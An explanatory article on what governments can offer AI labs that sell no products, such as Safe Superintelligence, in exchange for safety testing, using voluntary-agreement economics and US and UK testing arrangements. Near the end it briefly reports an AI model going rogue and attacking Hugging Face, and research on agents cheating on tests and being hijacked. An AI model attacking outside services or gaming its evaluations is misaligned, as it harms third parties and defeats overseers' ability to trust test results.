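# What governments can offer AI labs that sell no products in exchange for safety testing

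## Why is a lab that sells nothing harder for government testers to reach?

A handful of governments run testing bodies, organisations that examine advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. The American one, CAISSI, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency of the US Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and took its present name in 2026. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Neither body has a general power to make a company give it access, so a developer may lawfully refuse.

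Most developers that let testers in are about to sell something. A few well-funded labs work on the most advanced AI but sell and release nothing, or plan to hold everything back until very late. The best known of these no-product labs is Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI). They are harder to reach in large part because testing bodies and developers built their arrangements around product launches.

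### What a test is, and what the developer gets for it

A test begins when the developer gives testers access to the model, often to a version the public never gets. Developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. A model on sale will usually refuse to help anyone break into a computer network, including a government tester. From that refusal, testers learn that the safeguard worked that time, but not what the model could do without it. If the developer removes the safeguard, testers can give the model hard tasks, in hacking for instance, and record how far it gets. They can also test the safeguard itself by trying to trick the model past it.

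Staff from several agencies may take part in testing and send comments through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that CAISI convenes. The agreements allow for testing in classified environments, and testing can continue after a model goes on sale. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on state-of-the-art models that their developers had yet to release. Testers therefore already know how to evaluate a model that nobody can buy, so a lack of technique isn't what keeps them out of labs that sell nothing.

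The US AI Safety Institute announced its first agreements of this kind on 29 August 2024, with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company signed a memorandum of understanding that would give the institute access to the company's major new models before and after public release. The institute planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies, in close collaboration with the British institute, and to do joint research with the companies on how to measure and reduce risks.

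Government testing before release is a fairly good deal for a company with a launch coming. The company gets a free search for faults by people who may know things about weapons or foreign hackers that no private firm knows, and it gets the results while it can still act on them. It can also tell customers that the government has tested the model. NIST's announcement doesn't mention reassuring customers, so this benefit is an inference, but a bank choosing between two models would have an obvious use for the information. The company gives away little by showing the model to a government office early, since it will release the model to everyone in a few weeks anyway.

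The agreements of 5 May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's company xAI are similar. NIST presented them as building on the earlier partnerships, which it had renegotiated to fit the instructions of the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. In 2024 the institute wrote mostly about safety research, but by 2026 NIST was writing about national security and the state of international competition in AI. The agreements still centre on products. CAISI is the government's main point of contact for industry on *commercial* AI systems, it evaluates models before they are "publicly available", and one stated benefit of the agreements is "voluntary product improvements". A lab that has no commercial system and plans no public release could still sign a similar agreement, but most of the terms would not apply to it.

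### The access clauses of Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 concerns models with advanced cyber abilities, which broadly means skill at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. It directs several agencies to develop a classified benchmarking process for testing those abilities. The director of the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, then decides how well a model must do on the tests to count as a "covered frontier model". Section 3(b) gave the agencies 60 days, until 1 August 2026, to design a voluntary framework with AI developers.

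The framework has three parts. Under 3(b)(i), a developer can ask the government to determine whether a model "under development" meets the definition of a covered frontier model. Under 3(b)(ii), it can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release that model to "other trusted partners". Under 3(b)(iii), the developer and the government together choose the partners that get early access, to improve the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Elsewhere, the order gives rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples of critical infrastructure.

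The government's 30-day access window is counted back from a planned release. If a company plans to give a covered model to a group of banks and utilities on 1 October, the government's access can begin on 1 September at the earliest, even though the public might not get the model until later. If a lab has an equally capable model but no plan to give it to anyone, there is no date to count back from and the window never opens, however good the model is at breaking into computers. The lab can still volunteer access, but the framework provides no occasion for it.

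Clause 3(b)(i) applies to models under development and doesn't mention release, so it is the one clause in the order that could reach a lab with no products. Its reach is limited, because the developer has to come forward and the government then determines only whether the model's cyber skills meet a threshold. That threshold has no bearing on other questions raised by a lab trying to build systems more capable than people, such as whether the system does what its makers intend. Meeting the threshold would also have little effect, since the order attaches an access window to a covered model, and for this lab the window has no starting date. Still, somebody presumably has to run the model on the classified benchmark to make the determination, so a lab that asks for one would be granting some access.

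A lab that refuses testing faces no penalty under the order. Under Section 3(c), none of this may be read as authority for a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit to develop or release a model.

Governments have reasons to care about a model that a lab keeps in-house. Anyone who copies the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, has the model regardless of the lab's safeguards. The lab can also use the model in its own research, where it may misbehave without anyone outside noticing. And testers who wait for the launch will see the model when it is most capable and there is the least time left to change anything, especially if the lab plans only one release, at the very end.

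### Safe Superintelligence and labs like it

Superintelligence is AI that outdoes people across a broad range of tasks. In June 2024 Ilya Sutskever, the former chief scientist of OpenAI, announced that he was starting a company, Safe Superintelligence, to build a safe version of it. Hetzner (2024) reported in *Fortune* that his co-founders were Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, a former AI executive at Apple. The company's website says it has "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", and that its business model insulates safety, security and progress from short-term commercial pressure. Sutskever said there would be no products along the way. GZERO Media's *What is "safe" superintelligence?* reports that he meant safe as in nuclear safety, not "trust and safety", the internet companies' term for moderating content.

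Investors have paid a great deal for this. FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026), by a forecasting firm, counts three rounds:

- $1 billion in September 2024, at a valuation of $5 billion
- $2 billion in April 2025, at $32 billion
- $5 billion from the chipmaker Nvidia in July 2026, with no valuation disclosed

That makes about $8 billion, though SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) gives "more than $7 billion". Nvidia called its investment substantial but gave no figure, so the last $5 billion comes from press reports. SSI has roughly 50 staff in two offices, Palo Alto and Tel Aviv, so it has raised something like $160 million per employee.

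For a few weeks in the summer of 2026, SSI seemed about to release its first product. Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides is an investor, said on a podcast that a model would launch in August. On 26 August the Israeli business paper Globes reported that the launch was due by early the next week, and that some investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever for progress towards a product. But FutureSearch's *Will Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) publicly release or announce any AI model* (2026) reports that, as of 14 November, the company had released no model, product, research paper or API (a way for other software to use a model) in its 29 months of existence. A forecaster's page is not the best source for this, but the claim agrees with what SiliconANGLE wrote in July, and journalists are unlikely to have missed a first release from Sutskever.

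That could change. Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that even a "straight shot" at superintelligence would involve some gradual release. FutureSearch gives a 42% chance that SSI will have shown the public nothing by the end of 2028, and considers a research paper or demonstration the most likely first public output, at 30%. A paper would make no difference under the executive order, because the order's access window depends on the release of a model.

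SSI is the extreme case, but many of the new research start-ups that the press calls "neolabs" also sell nothing. Singh, in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, cites a count by *The Economist* of 29 neolabs founded over two years. Together they had raised $23 billion, and fewer than 35% had a commercial offering, so at least 19 were selling nothing. Ámbito's *Neolabs*, in the Argentine financial press, gives some examples from 2026. AMI Labs, which the former Meta scientist Yann LeCun is behind, raised about $1 billion in March to work on AI that understands the physical world. Mirendil raised $200 million in June. Flapping Airplanes, which wants to train models with less data and computing power, raised $180 million in January and a further $1 billion by October, with no product on the market.

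Few of these firms would be a priority for a testing body. AMI Labs and Flapping Airplanes are looking for new methods, which may take years to produce a model that could hurt anyone. Some neolabs also start selling products quickly. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, raised $2 billion and has since launched Tinker, a service for customising models. SSI is different because it plans to sell nothing and has the money to stick to that plan.

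### What the lab lacks, and what it fears

Most of the usual bargain between tester and developer does not apply to a lab like SSI. Without a release date, the testers don't know when to ask for access, and the lab has no deadline that would make an answer urgent. It is also unclear what they should test, because a lab in the middle of its research has several unfinished models instead of the finished one a company has before a launch. A finding about any of them may be out of date by the time the testers write it up.

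Safe Superintelligence (SSI) has no customers to reassure. Investors are the nearest equivalent, and they can examine the lab's work themselves. Nvidia invested after what NVIDIA (2026) called "rare access" to SSI's research. It was presumably judging whether the work was promising rather than whether it was dangerous, but that was the judgement SSI needed. A bad test result can't damage sales that SSI doesn't have, and SSI has no government contract to lose by being uncooperative. Free testing is also less useful to SSI, because many of the faults a commercial developer wants to avoid appear when millions of people use its model, and SSI has no public users.

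Reputation is harder to assess. SSI has one, since investors backed it because of Sutskever's name and a promise of safety. But outsiders can't easily tell whether the company is keeping that promise when they have no products to use or publications to read. If SSI turned down a testing body, the public might never learn that it had been asked.

Safe Superintelligence may want safety tests for their own sake. It states that it will advance capabilities as fast as possible while making sure that its safety "always remains ahead", and an outside check would be a good way to show this. But the government's tests don't fully match the lab's concerns. CAISI describes its work in terms of national security, and that sort of testing is largely about what a hostile person could do with a model. Sutskever's comparison with nuclear safety suggests that he worries more about what the system might do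 by itself, and he may well think his own researchers understand that problem better than government officials do.

The lab has to weigh these thin benefits against the risks of letting people in, the most obvious of which is a leak. A commercial developer whose model leaks during testing loses a few weeks' head start on its announcement. SSI would lose much more, because its research is nearly all it has apart from its staff and computers, and evaluators "from across government" are a lot of people to trust with it. Executive Order 14409 seems to anticipate this objection, since it makes the government's access under 3(b)(ii) subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure. Those protections come with the access window, though, so it isn't clear that they would cover a lab that used only 3(b)(i).

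Staff time may be a more immediate worry. The lab's staff have to prepare a version of the model, build a way for the testers to access it, answer their questions and read their findings. If that takes two engineers a month, a company with thousands of employees won't notice, but at SSI those two engineers are 4% of the staff.

Even honest testers who spend weeks with a model find out what it is unusually good at, and may start to guess how its makers built it. People also move between government and industry, and SSI already has reason to be wary of its rivals. According to FutureSearch, Meta reportedly tried to buy SSI in 2025 and, when Sutskever refused, hired Gross away. A lab that has disclosed nothing about its methods gives up more by showing a model to an outsider than a lab whose models anyone can pay to use.

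A simpler explanation is that SSI may have had nothing worth testing. The Nvidia deal was meant to let it scale up research that it had so far done with about a tenth of the computing power, and FutureSearch doesn't expect it to have a model that matches the leading ones until around April 2031. If that is right, the lack of government tests in 2026 did the public very little harm. But outsiders have no good way to tell when SSI does have something worth testing, and FutureSearch expects it to catch up with the leading models without showing the public anything first.

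There appears to be no public agreement between a testing body and a lab that sells no products. The two NIST announcements name OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, all of which sell AI products. They do not name SSI, AMI Labs, Mirendil or Flapping Airplanes. A lab could have a private understanding with CAISI or UK AISI, and one that publishes nothing would have little reason to announce it.

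## When does a lab gain by accepting tests it could refuse?

SSI can turn a testing body away and carry on as before. A state that wants to test its models therefore has to make the lab better off for agreeing or worse off for refusing. Economists worked out how to add up these gains and losses for factories and farms, and the method fits an AI lab with little change. The lab gains by accepting tests if

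b − c + qD > 0

where:

- b is the added value of the inducement, meaning the part of the state's offer that the lab would not get if it refused
- c is what access costs the lab, including the risk of a leak
- q is the threat of compulsion, meaning the chance that refusing leads to compulsory tests
- D is the extra cost of those compulsory tests to the lab, compared with no tests at all

The average loss from refusing is q times D. If the lab sees no threat, q is zero and b alone has to be at least as large as c.

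### A worked example

Suppose a lab is worth $32 billion, roughly the value of SSI according to *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA, que não tem produto* (2026), an article in the Brazilian publication Exame. All other numbers in this example are invented.

The lab thinks that letting testers in creates a 0.1% chance of its research leaking through them, and that a leak would destroy a fifth of its $32 billion value, or $6.4 billion. The expected loss is 0.1% of that, or $6.4 million. Staff time on the tests costs another $1 million, so access costs $7.4 million in total.

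The state offers security help worth $10 million to the lab. The lab comes out $2.6 million ahead and accepts.

Now suppose the state would give the lab $8 million of that help even if it refused testing, because the state doesn't want foreign spies to steal the model. Accepting the tests would then bring the lab only $2 million in extra help, which is $5.4 million less than accepting would cost. The lab therefore refuses, even though the state is offering the same help as before.

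Finally, suppose the lab comes to believe that refusing carries a 10% chance of compulsory tests, which would cost it $60 million. Refusing now has an expected cost of $6 million. Accepting therefore leaves the lab $0.6 million ahead (2 − 7.4 + 6), so it accepts again.

That last margin is small. If the risk of a leak were 0.11% instead of 0.1%, the lab would refuse. Nobody can estimate such a risk to a hundredth of a percentage point, so this calculation can't predict what a real lab will do, but it can help show which changes would matter. For example, a leak costs a lab more when the lab is worth more. At a value of $64 billion, the leak risk alone would cost the lab $12.8 million, and it would refuse the original $10 million offer. A state therefore has to offer more for the same tests as a lab becomes more valuable, unless it can make its testers less likely to leak. Halving the leak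 risk in the original example is worth $3.2 million to the lab, and might cost the state less than providing $3.2 million of extra help.

The calculation also treats a 0.1% chance of losing $6.4 billion as no worse than a certain loss of $6.4 million. That may suit an investor with stakes in dozens of companies, but Sutskever and his staff have only one, and they would presumably pay more than $6.4 million to avoid the risk.

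The added value of a state's help depends on what the help is worth to the lab, not on what the state spends. If a lab with billions in the bank could hire a private firm to do the same security work for $3 million, the state's help is worth at most $3 million to it, even if the state spends $10 million. This limit doesn't apply to help the lab can't buy, such as secret intelligence.

A state can give labs more reason to accept tests by helping only those that do. But then it has to be willing to leave uncooperative labs more vulnerable to theft. If a theft would hurt the state as much as the lab, the lab has good reason to expect the help anyway.

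### The economics of voluntary agreements

Governments began signing agreements with polluting industries in large numbers in the early 1990s, often instead of passing laws. The economists Kathleen Segerson and Thomas Miceli studied when a firm would sign such an agreement under the threat of a law, first in a working paper, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997), and then in a journal article, *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998). In the working paper, they found that a regulator and a single firm can always reach an agreement that suits both, and that the firm will generally cut pollution further if the law is more likely. If the law is likely enough, the agreement can, but does not necessarily, achieve as much as the best possible policy.

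The closest match to the lab's condition is in a related paper, *Mandatory vs. Voluntary Approaches to Food Safety* (Segerson, 1998). In its model, a firm can take safety measures voluntarily, at a cost of Cv, and receive a subsidy, S. If it does nothing, there is a probability r that the government will impose the same measures, at a cost of Cm. The model also includes sales, public goodwill and the damages the firm would pay if its food made people ill. For a lab with no sales, if goodwill and damages also make little difference, the condition reduces to S − Cv + rCm ≥ 0, which is the formula above with different symbols.

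In Segerson's analysis, a firm that is certain to face compulsory measures if it refuses will always act voluntarily, even without a subsidy, because it can choose the cheapest method and may earn some goodwill. With no subsidy and no threat, it acts only when extra sales and lower damages outweigh the cost. These market incentives work best when customers can judge how safe the food is. They work badly for pollution, because most of the people harmed are not the polluter's customers, so governments have relied on subsidies and threats instead. A lab with no products is in much the same position as a polluter, because its model could hurt people but none of them are customers who might take their business elsewhere.

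The cost of a threatened law, D, includes lobbying against it as well as complying with whatever passes. A polluter facing a new law pays for first one and then the other in the model in Glachant's *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement* (2004). A lab might agree to voluntary tests just to avoid the cost of lobbying, even if it expected a fairly mild law.

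*Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation* (Segerson, 2018) reviews the literature and cites several researchers who argue that voluntary approaches work best alongside a strong threat of regulation. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) considers programmes that offer firms modest technical help and good publicity, and argues that they may be weak tools that governments use when political opposition rules out a tax. Much of what a testing body can offer a lab is also modest technical help. Where lawmakers have no plans to require testing, the inducement alone has to make granting access worthwhile for the lab.

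### Why one lab's refusal changes little

If there is only one firm, it can prevent the law by signing. With several firms, one law covers all of them, and each firm's signature is only a small part of what lawmakers consider. The q in the formula should therefore be only the amount by which the lab's own refusal raises the chance of compulsory tests. Suppose the lab in the example thinks that compulsory tests are 10% likely if it signs and 10.5% likely if it doesn't. Then q is 0.5%, the threat is worth $300,000 instead of $6 million, and the lab refuses.

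Economists call this free-riding, and Segerson and Miceli found that it can make an agreement less likely when there are several firms. Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, give an example in which two identical firms each emit 10 units of pollution and make a profit of $100. The regulator will impose a tax if the firms don't cut their total emissions from 20 units to 16 themselves. Under the tax, each firm would cut its emissions to 8 units and make $64. If both firms cut to 8 voluntarily, each makes $96.

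But if one firm cuts, the other can make more, $100, by carrying on as before. The firm that cuts must then go down to 6 units to meet the target, and makes $84. That is still more than it would make under the tax, so it has no reason to stop. The stable result is that one firm makes the whole cut. If the regulator asks for a total of 12 units, a firm that cuts alone makes only $36, the same as under the tax, so refusal by both firms also becomes a stable result.

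Dawson and Segerson are not very worried about free-riding, since in their model enough firms take part to meet the target anyway. Their reasoning doesn't carry over well to AI. One factory can cut emissions on another's behalf because only the total matters, but the government learns nothing about SSI's model by testing OpenAI's. And the companies that have already signed agreements with the US testing body may have made a law look less necessary, which would make refusing even less risky for everyone else.

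AI firms also share an interest in preventing accidents. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) compares the industry with nuclear power, where the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island damaged public trust. An AI accident on that scale could hurt every developer, but a purely self-interested firm would rather let its rivals pay to prevent it. The paper argues that a mandate could therefore raise the firms' profits as well as public welfare.

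A single refusal could matter more if somebody made it public. If SSI were the only well-funded lab to turn testers away, a legislator who wanted compulsory testing could use it as a strong example. A government could avoid relying on publicity by exempting labs that sign testing agreements from part of a law's burden, much as the EU presumes that developers who sign its code of practice comply with its AI Act. A lab that refused would then face the full burden, whatever other labs did.

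### The shallowest access that counts

If the state pays a fixed reward for signing an agreement, the lab gains most from the agreement that costs it least. In the example, the lab spent $7.4 million to earn $10 million, a gain of $2.6 million. Suppose it could also qualify by showing the testers an old model for one supervised afternoon, at a cost of $50,000. The lab would then gain $9.95 million, but the testers would learn almost nothing.

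Segerson's food model leaves this problem out by assuming that voluntary measures protect people as well as compulsory ones would. Later models drop the assumption. In Fleckinger and Glachant (2010), *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate*, the regulator and the firm bargain over how much pollution the firm will cut, and the firm rejects any agreement that costs more than the law's expected cost. If the firm has done nothing yet and the law has a one-in-ten chance of passing, it will accept an agreement that costs up to a tenth as much as the law. By the same reasoning, a lab will accept tests that cost it at most b + qD. If the added value b is $2 million and the threat qD is worth $6 million, the lab will refuse any tests that cost it more than $8 million, even if thorough testing would cost $20 million.

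The firm in that model can also act in advance to limit what the regulator can get from it. If it makes a small improvement before the talks begin, a law would achieve less, so the regulator puts less effort into getting one passed. This weakens the threat of a law and leads to a weaker agreement. A lab might do the same by publishing its own safety policy or hiring a friendly private evaluator. Fleckinger and Glachant found that these early steps leave society worse off if an agreement follows, but better off if the regulator's only option is to seek a law.

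The main result of Manzini (2000), *A Bargaining Model of Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, is that when a regulator bargains with several firms at once, the toughest firm may set the terms. If this holds for AI, a testing body that offered every lab the same agreement would get only the terms the most resistant lab would accept. Even after signing, a lab can leave the effort to others. Delmas and Keller (2005), in *Free riding in voluntary environmental programs*, studied such free-riding in WasteWise, a waste programme run by the US Environmental Protection Agency.

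Testers have reasons not to object to shallow access. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), developers have considerable control over the terms of voluntary evaluations, and evaluators who want to see the next model may feel pressure to avoid findings that would upset the developer. A testing body that had spent a year seeking access from SSI would find it hard to announce that the access it got was worthless. *Beyond Training* (2026) makes a related criticism, arguing that the AI industry's voluntary rules mostly write down what willing companies already do.

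The state could base what it offers on how deep the access a lab gives testers is, rather than on whether the lab signs an agreement. To do that, it would have to define deep access in advance for a lab whose research it has never seen.

### Going back on the deal

One side usually has to deliver first. If the state's engineers secure the lab's network in March and the tests are due in June, the lab already has its $10 million of help before testing starts. The tests would still cost it $7.4 million and bring nothing more, so its best move is to find a reason to postpone them, unless it fears losing something later. If the tests come first, the lab risks never getting the help, because the testers have already learned what they wanted and the officials who promised the help may have moved on or lost their budget.

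Glachant points out that voluntary agreements with polluters are rarely legally binding, apart from a few in Belgium and the Netherlands. If a firm breaks its promise, the regulator can respond only by seeking a law. A firm therefore keeps its promise only if doing so costs less than the later law, after discounting for the delay. Some firms may sign with no intention of complying, just to delay the law. The threat of a law is especially weak for a lab that expects to build superintelligence soon. If compulsory tests are five years away and the lab expects to finish in four, the threat gives it no reason to keep its promise.

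To keep working, a threat has to continue after the firm has done what it promised. *Nonpoint pollution control* (Segerson and Wu, 2006) models farmers whose fields pollute a lake or river, and a regulator who will tax them if the water isn't clean enough. If the threat ends once the farmers have met the target, they stop making an effort. The regulator can foresee this, so its promise not to impose the tax isn't believable either. The model avoids this problem by having the regulator renew the threat in every period. The results also hold if the regulator threatens to cut the farmers' subsidies instead. A government with no power to compel tests could likewise offer a lab security help a year at a time and stop if the lab turned testers away.

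Companies that can't trust each other sometimes do better under a law that binds them all. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a case in which one developer invests in an AI system's safety, and then a second developer adapts the system and invests in its safety too. Both would gain if each invested a little more, but the second would gain even more by breaking an agreement to do so once the first had invested. A suitable legal minimum for both prevents this, so rational developers might ask for one. A law is less help to a lab that doesn't trust the state, because the state can change the law, but a contract that courts will enforce would give the lab some protection.

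## What can the testing body itself offer?

CAISSI, whose full name is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, can offer a lab expert tests, staff time, secrecy and a share in inventions. It has very little money, and other agencies control most of the bigger incentives, such as computing power, contracts and security clearances.

### The cooperative research agreement

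Since 1986, American law has had a standard form for joint research between a government laboratory and a private firm, the cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA (15 U.S.C. § 3710a). The laboratory may contribute staff, services, facilities, equipment and intellectual property, with or without charging for them, but it may not give the firm money.

The firm may pay the laboratory, though, and the laboratory can use the money to hire staff beyond its normal limit. SSI could therefore pay for its own testing. CAISI's allocation for a whole year is $10 million, which SSI could easily afford. But testers who owed their jobs to SSI would find it awkward to give SSI bad news.

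Trade secrets that the firm hands over stay confidential, and the section sets no time limit on this. The laboratory can also protect results of the joint work, such as a test report that government staff wrote, for up to five years, but only if they would have counted as trade secrets or confidential business information had they come from the firm. This protection includes an exemption from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. The agency can extend the protection to as much as 30 years for information, including nuclear technology, that could reasonably take that long to commercialize.

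Five years may be too short for SSI. FutureSearch expects SSI to match the leading models around April 2031. If CAISSI wrote a report on one of its models in January 2027, the protection would run out in January 2032, nine months after SSI caught up. The longer period is meant for information that is being brought to market, a condition that may be hard for SSI to meet because it wants to sell nothing until the end of its project.

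The lab also gives up some rights to what its employees invent under the agreement. It keeps the title but normally grants the government a free, permanent licence to use the invention, or to have others use it on the government's behalf. If a government employee makes the invention, the lab can choose an exclusive licence for an agreed field of use. If an SSI researcher found a better way to train models during the joint work, the government might gain a right to use it. SSI could probably avoid this by limiting the joint work to testing models it has already trained.

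A CRADA suits a lab with no products because nothing in section 3710a depends on a launch. The agreement covers "specified research or development efforts" that fit the government laboratory's mission, so testers could examine an unfinished model whenever the two sides chose. The head of the agency may reserve 30 days to block or change an agreement. The government laboratory's director must also give special consideration to small businesses, and SSI, with about 50 staff, might qualify despite its $32 billion valuation.

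### What the big developers signed

The large AI companies seem to have signed something looser. OpenAI and Anthropic signed memoranda of understanding in 2024, and a government spokesperson told Axios that those partnerships continue under "updated MOUs" (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). NIST (2026) also listed the agreements with the leading labs as memoranda in March slides for its advisory committee. NIST's May announcement doesn't give the legal form of the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, but they are probably memoranda too, since NIST presented them as building on the earlier partnerships.

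Under these memoranda, the government shares its test results with the company in confidence. The company waives its terms of service, which would otherwise bar testers from trying to break the model's safeguards, but SSI has no terms of service to waive.

Most of the organisations that NIST lists as having CRADAs or data agreements help CAISI with testing. They include the data company Scale AI, the think tank RAND, two universities, and METR and SecureBio, which evaluate AI models for dangerous abilities. These agreements give CAISI access to proprietary data and private benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). More than 290 other organisations have joined a single CRADA through NIST's AI Consortium.

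The difference matters to a lab that fears leaks. A memorandum of understanding usually records what two parties intend to do, and courts often won't enforce it. The secrecy rules in section 3710a protect a firm that signs a CRADA. Under a memorandum, a firm would have to rely on other law, such as the general exemption for trade secrets, which may not cover a report the government wrote itself. CAISI could therefore offer SSI better legal protection than it seems to have given OpenAI, at almost no cost.

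Another CRADA might help with the leak itself. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the testing body agreed to do research with OpenMined, a non-profit that writes software for computing on data that its owner won't hand over. The broad idea is that a tester sends a test to the machine that holds the model and gets back only the result. The tester never holds the model weights, and the lab needn't see the test questions, which may be secret.

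In the example in the previous section, halving the risk of a leak was worth $3.2 million to the lab, so a method like this could do more to secure a deal than most gifts. But OpenMined and CAISSI were starting a research project and had no finished service to offer. Testers would also still learn what the model is good at, because they need to know that to do their job.

### What Britain can add

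UK AISI is an office within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has testing arrangements with several developers, and Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* reported that Microsoft had announced an agreement with it similar to the American one. The texts of these agreements don't appear to be public, so their legal form is uncertain. The department signed two broader memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025 that are not legally binding, and the testing agreements may well be non-binding too.

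Unlike CAISI under a CRADA, UK AISI can give money. It runs grant programmes for outside researchers, including the Alignment Project, which has offered grants of up to £1 million along with cloud computing. That is a lot for a university group, but SSI has raised billions of dollars, so £1 million would make almost no difference to it, and the paperwork might take more of its attention than the grant was worth. Grants would suit a much smaller no-product lab that is still looking for its first large investor, but a testing body has less reason to worry about the models of a lab with so little money.

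### Ten million dollars a year

CAISI's allocation of $10 million a year is about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), so UK AISI has roughly $80 million. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that CAISI's figure was the same in each of the last three fiscal years. For 2026, Congress set that amount as a maximum, providing "up to $10,000,000" out of at least $55 million for all of NIST's AI work, according to Federal Budget IQ.

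The centre's budget may grow. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) describes a request to raise it from $11 million, slightly more than the figure in the press, to $28 million in fiscal 2027. The administration made the request while proposing to cut NIST's laboratory programmes as a whole from about $844 million to $729 million. A House bill to establish the centre in law would provide $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, told a hearing in July that the centre needed closer to $100 million, but he had already withdrawn an amendment for that amount because nobody knew exactly what the centre would need.

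CAISSI's budget determines how much attention a lab can expect. If CAISSI spent its entire $10 million on testing and divided it evenly among SSI and the five developers that have announced agreements, each would get about $1.7 million of testing a year. In the previous section's example, access cost the lab $7.4 million, so the testing would have to be worth more than four times what the government spent on it to make up for that. That is possible, because some of the knowledge behind the tests has no market price. But the real share would be smaller, because CAISSI also studies Chinese models and writes guidelines.

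Money also affects who does the testing. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the same hearing that the experts the centre needs could easily earn more in the private sector, and that he wanted talented people to come for "tours of duty". This is a sensible way to staff a small office, but it would mean that someone who examines SSI's model one year might work for OpenAI the next.

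### Tests that draw on secrets

CAISI's most unusual offer is testing by people with classified knowledge, which matters most for weapons. A private evaluator can ask a model how to make a dangerous substance and compare the answer with published science. But if the hardest step is secret, the evaluator may not know which answers would help a weapon-maker, and the people who do know can't write down their questions outside a secure facility. The government can run the model inside one, where weapons experts ask the questions and judge the answers.

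CAISSI relies on other agencies for much of this knowledge. It chairs the TRAINS Taskforce, whose other members, according to NIST, are:

- the Department of Homeland Security, including its cybersecurity agency, CISA
- the Department of Energy, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons
- the Department of War
- the National Security Agency
- the National Institutes of Health

One of the taskforce's goals is to share its findings with national security partners for use in their own work. This is reasonable for a government that wants to know what AI can do, but it weakens an offer of secrecy. A lab that shows its model to CAISSI may find that several agencies, including the one that collects foreign signals intelligence, have read about what the model can do. The lab could ask for a limit on this sharing in its agreement, and it might value that limit more than a longer period of confidentiality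 towards the public.

Anthropic's work on nuclear safeguards shows what classified testing can do for a commercial developer. From 2024, experts at the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, tested whether Claude could help someone with them. The agency then gave Anthropic a set of warning signs, which the company used to build a classifier, a program that flags worrying conversations. In August 2025, Anthropic announced the result and said it was already using the classifier on Claude's traffic. Anthropic could hardly have designed this protection alone, and the classifier also helps the agency by watching for nuclear misuse of a popular chatbot. But the Energy Department could do this work with Anthropic directly, so even the testing body's best inducement is partly another agency's to offer.

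Testing for ordinary security faults requires less secret information. NIST noted that OpenAI and Anthropic both published accounts of security improvements they made after CAISI and UK AISI tested their systems.

### What this is worth without users

SSI would have no use for a classifier like Anthropic's, because it has no users whose conversations need monitoring. It would also have no use for most other help with safeguards, because if only 50 employees can access a model, the lab can decide which of them to trust.

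A lab could still learn something from the tests. If they showed that its model could help build a biological weapon, the lab would have a reason to guard the weights better. That finding would be most useful to a lab that was unsure how much to spend on security. SSI already has strong reasons to spend a lot, because it has research secrets to protect, so a frightening test result might not change its plans much.

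A model can also do harm with no customer involved. At the July hearing, Obernolte mentioned OpenAI's disclosure that week that one of its models had gone rogue and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and tools. SSI's researchers may well use their own models as agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, and an agent that is good at hacking could do the same. CAISSI's cyber tests could measure how good SSI's agents are at hacking. They would be less useful for predicting whether an agent would ever try it, which probably interests Sutskever more.

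CAISSI has done some work closer to that question. NIST describes research on how agents cheat on standard tests to get higher scores, and a system that measures how much effort it takes to hijack an agent, meaning to make it follow an attacker's instructions. A lab whose safety plan depends on its own tests would want to know about cheating. But SSI can read any methods the centre publishes without letting anyone in, so published methods give it no added reason to grant access. Associated Press reports that the centre has recently stopped publishing research, which has the small advantage that it can offer the unpublished work privately.

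I think the whole package is worth something to SSI, but much less than the burden of giving access. Its value could rise quickly if SSI planned a release, because the lab would then need the safeguards it can ignore today.

### Private evaluators

SSI could also hire its own testers. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators work inside a company over a long period, so the arrangement needs no release date. It would suit a lab with several unfinished models better than a pre-launch test.

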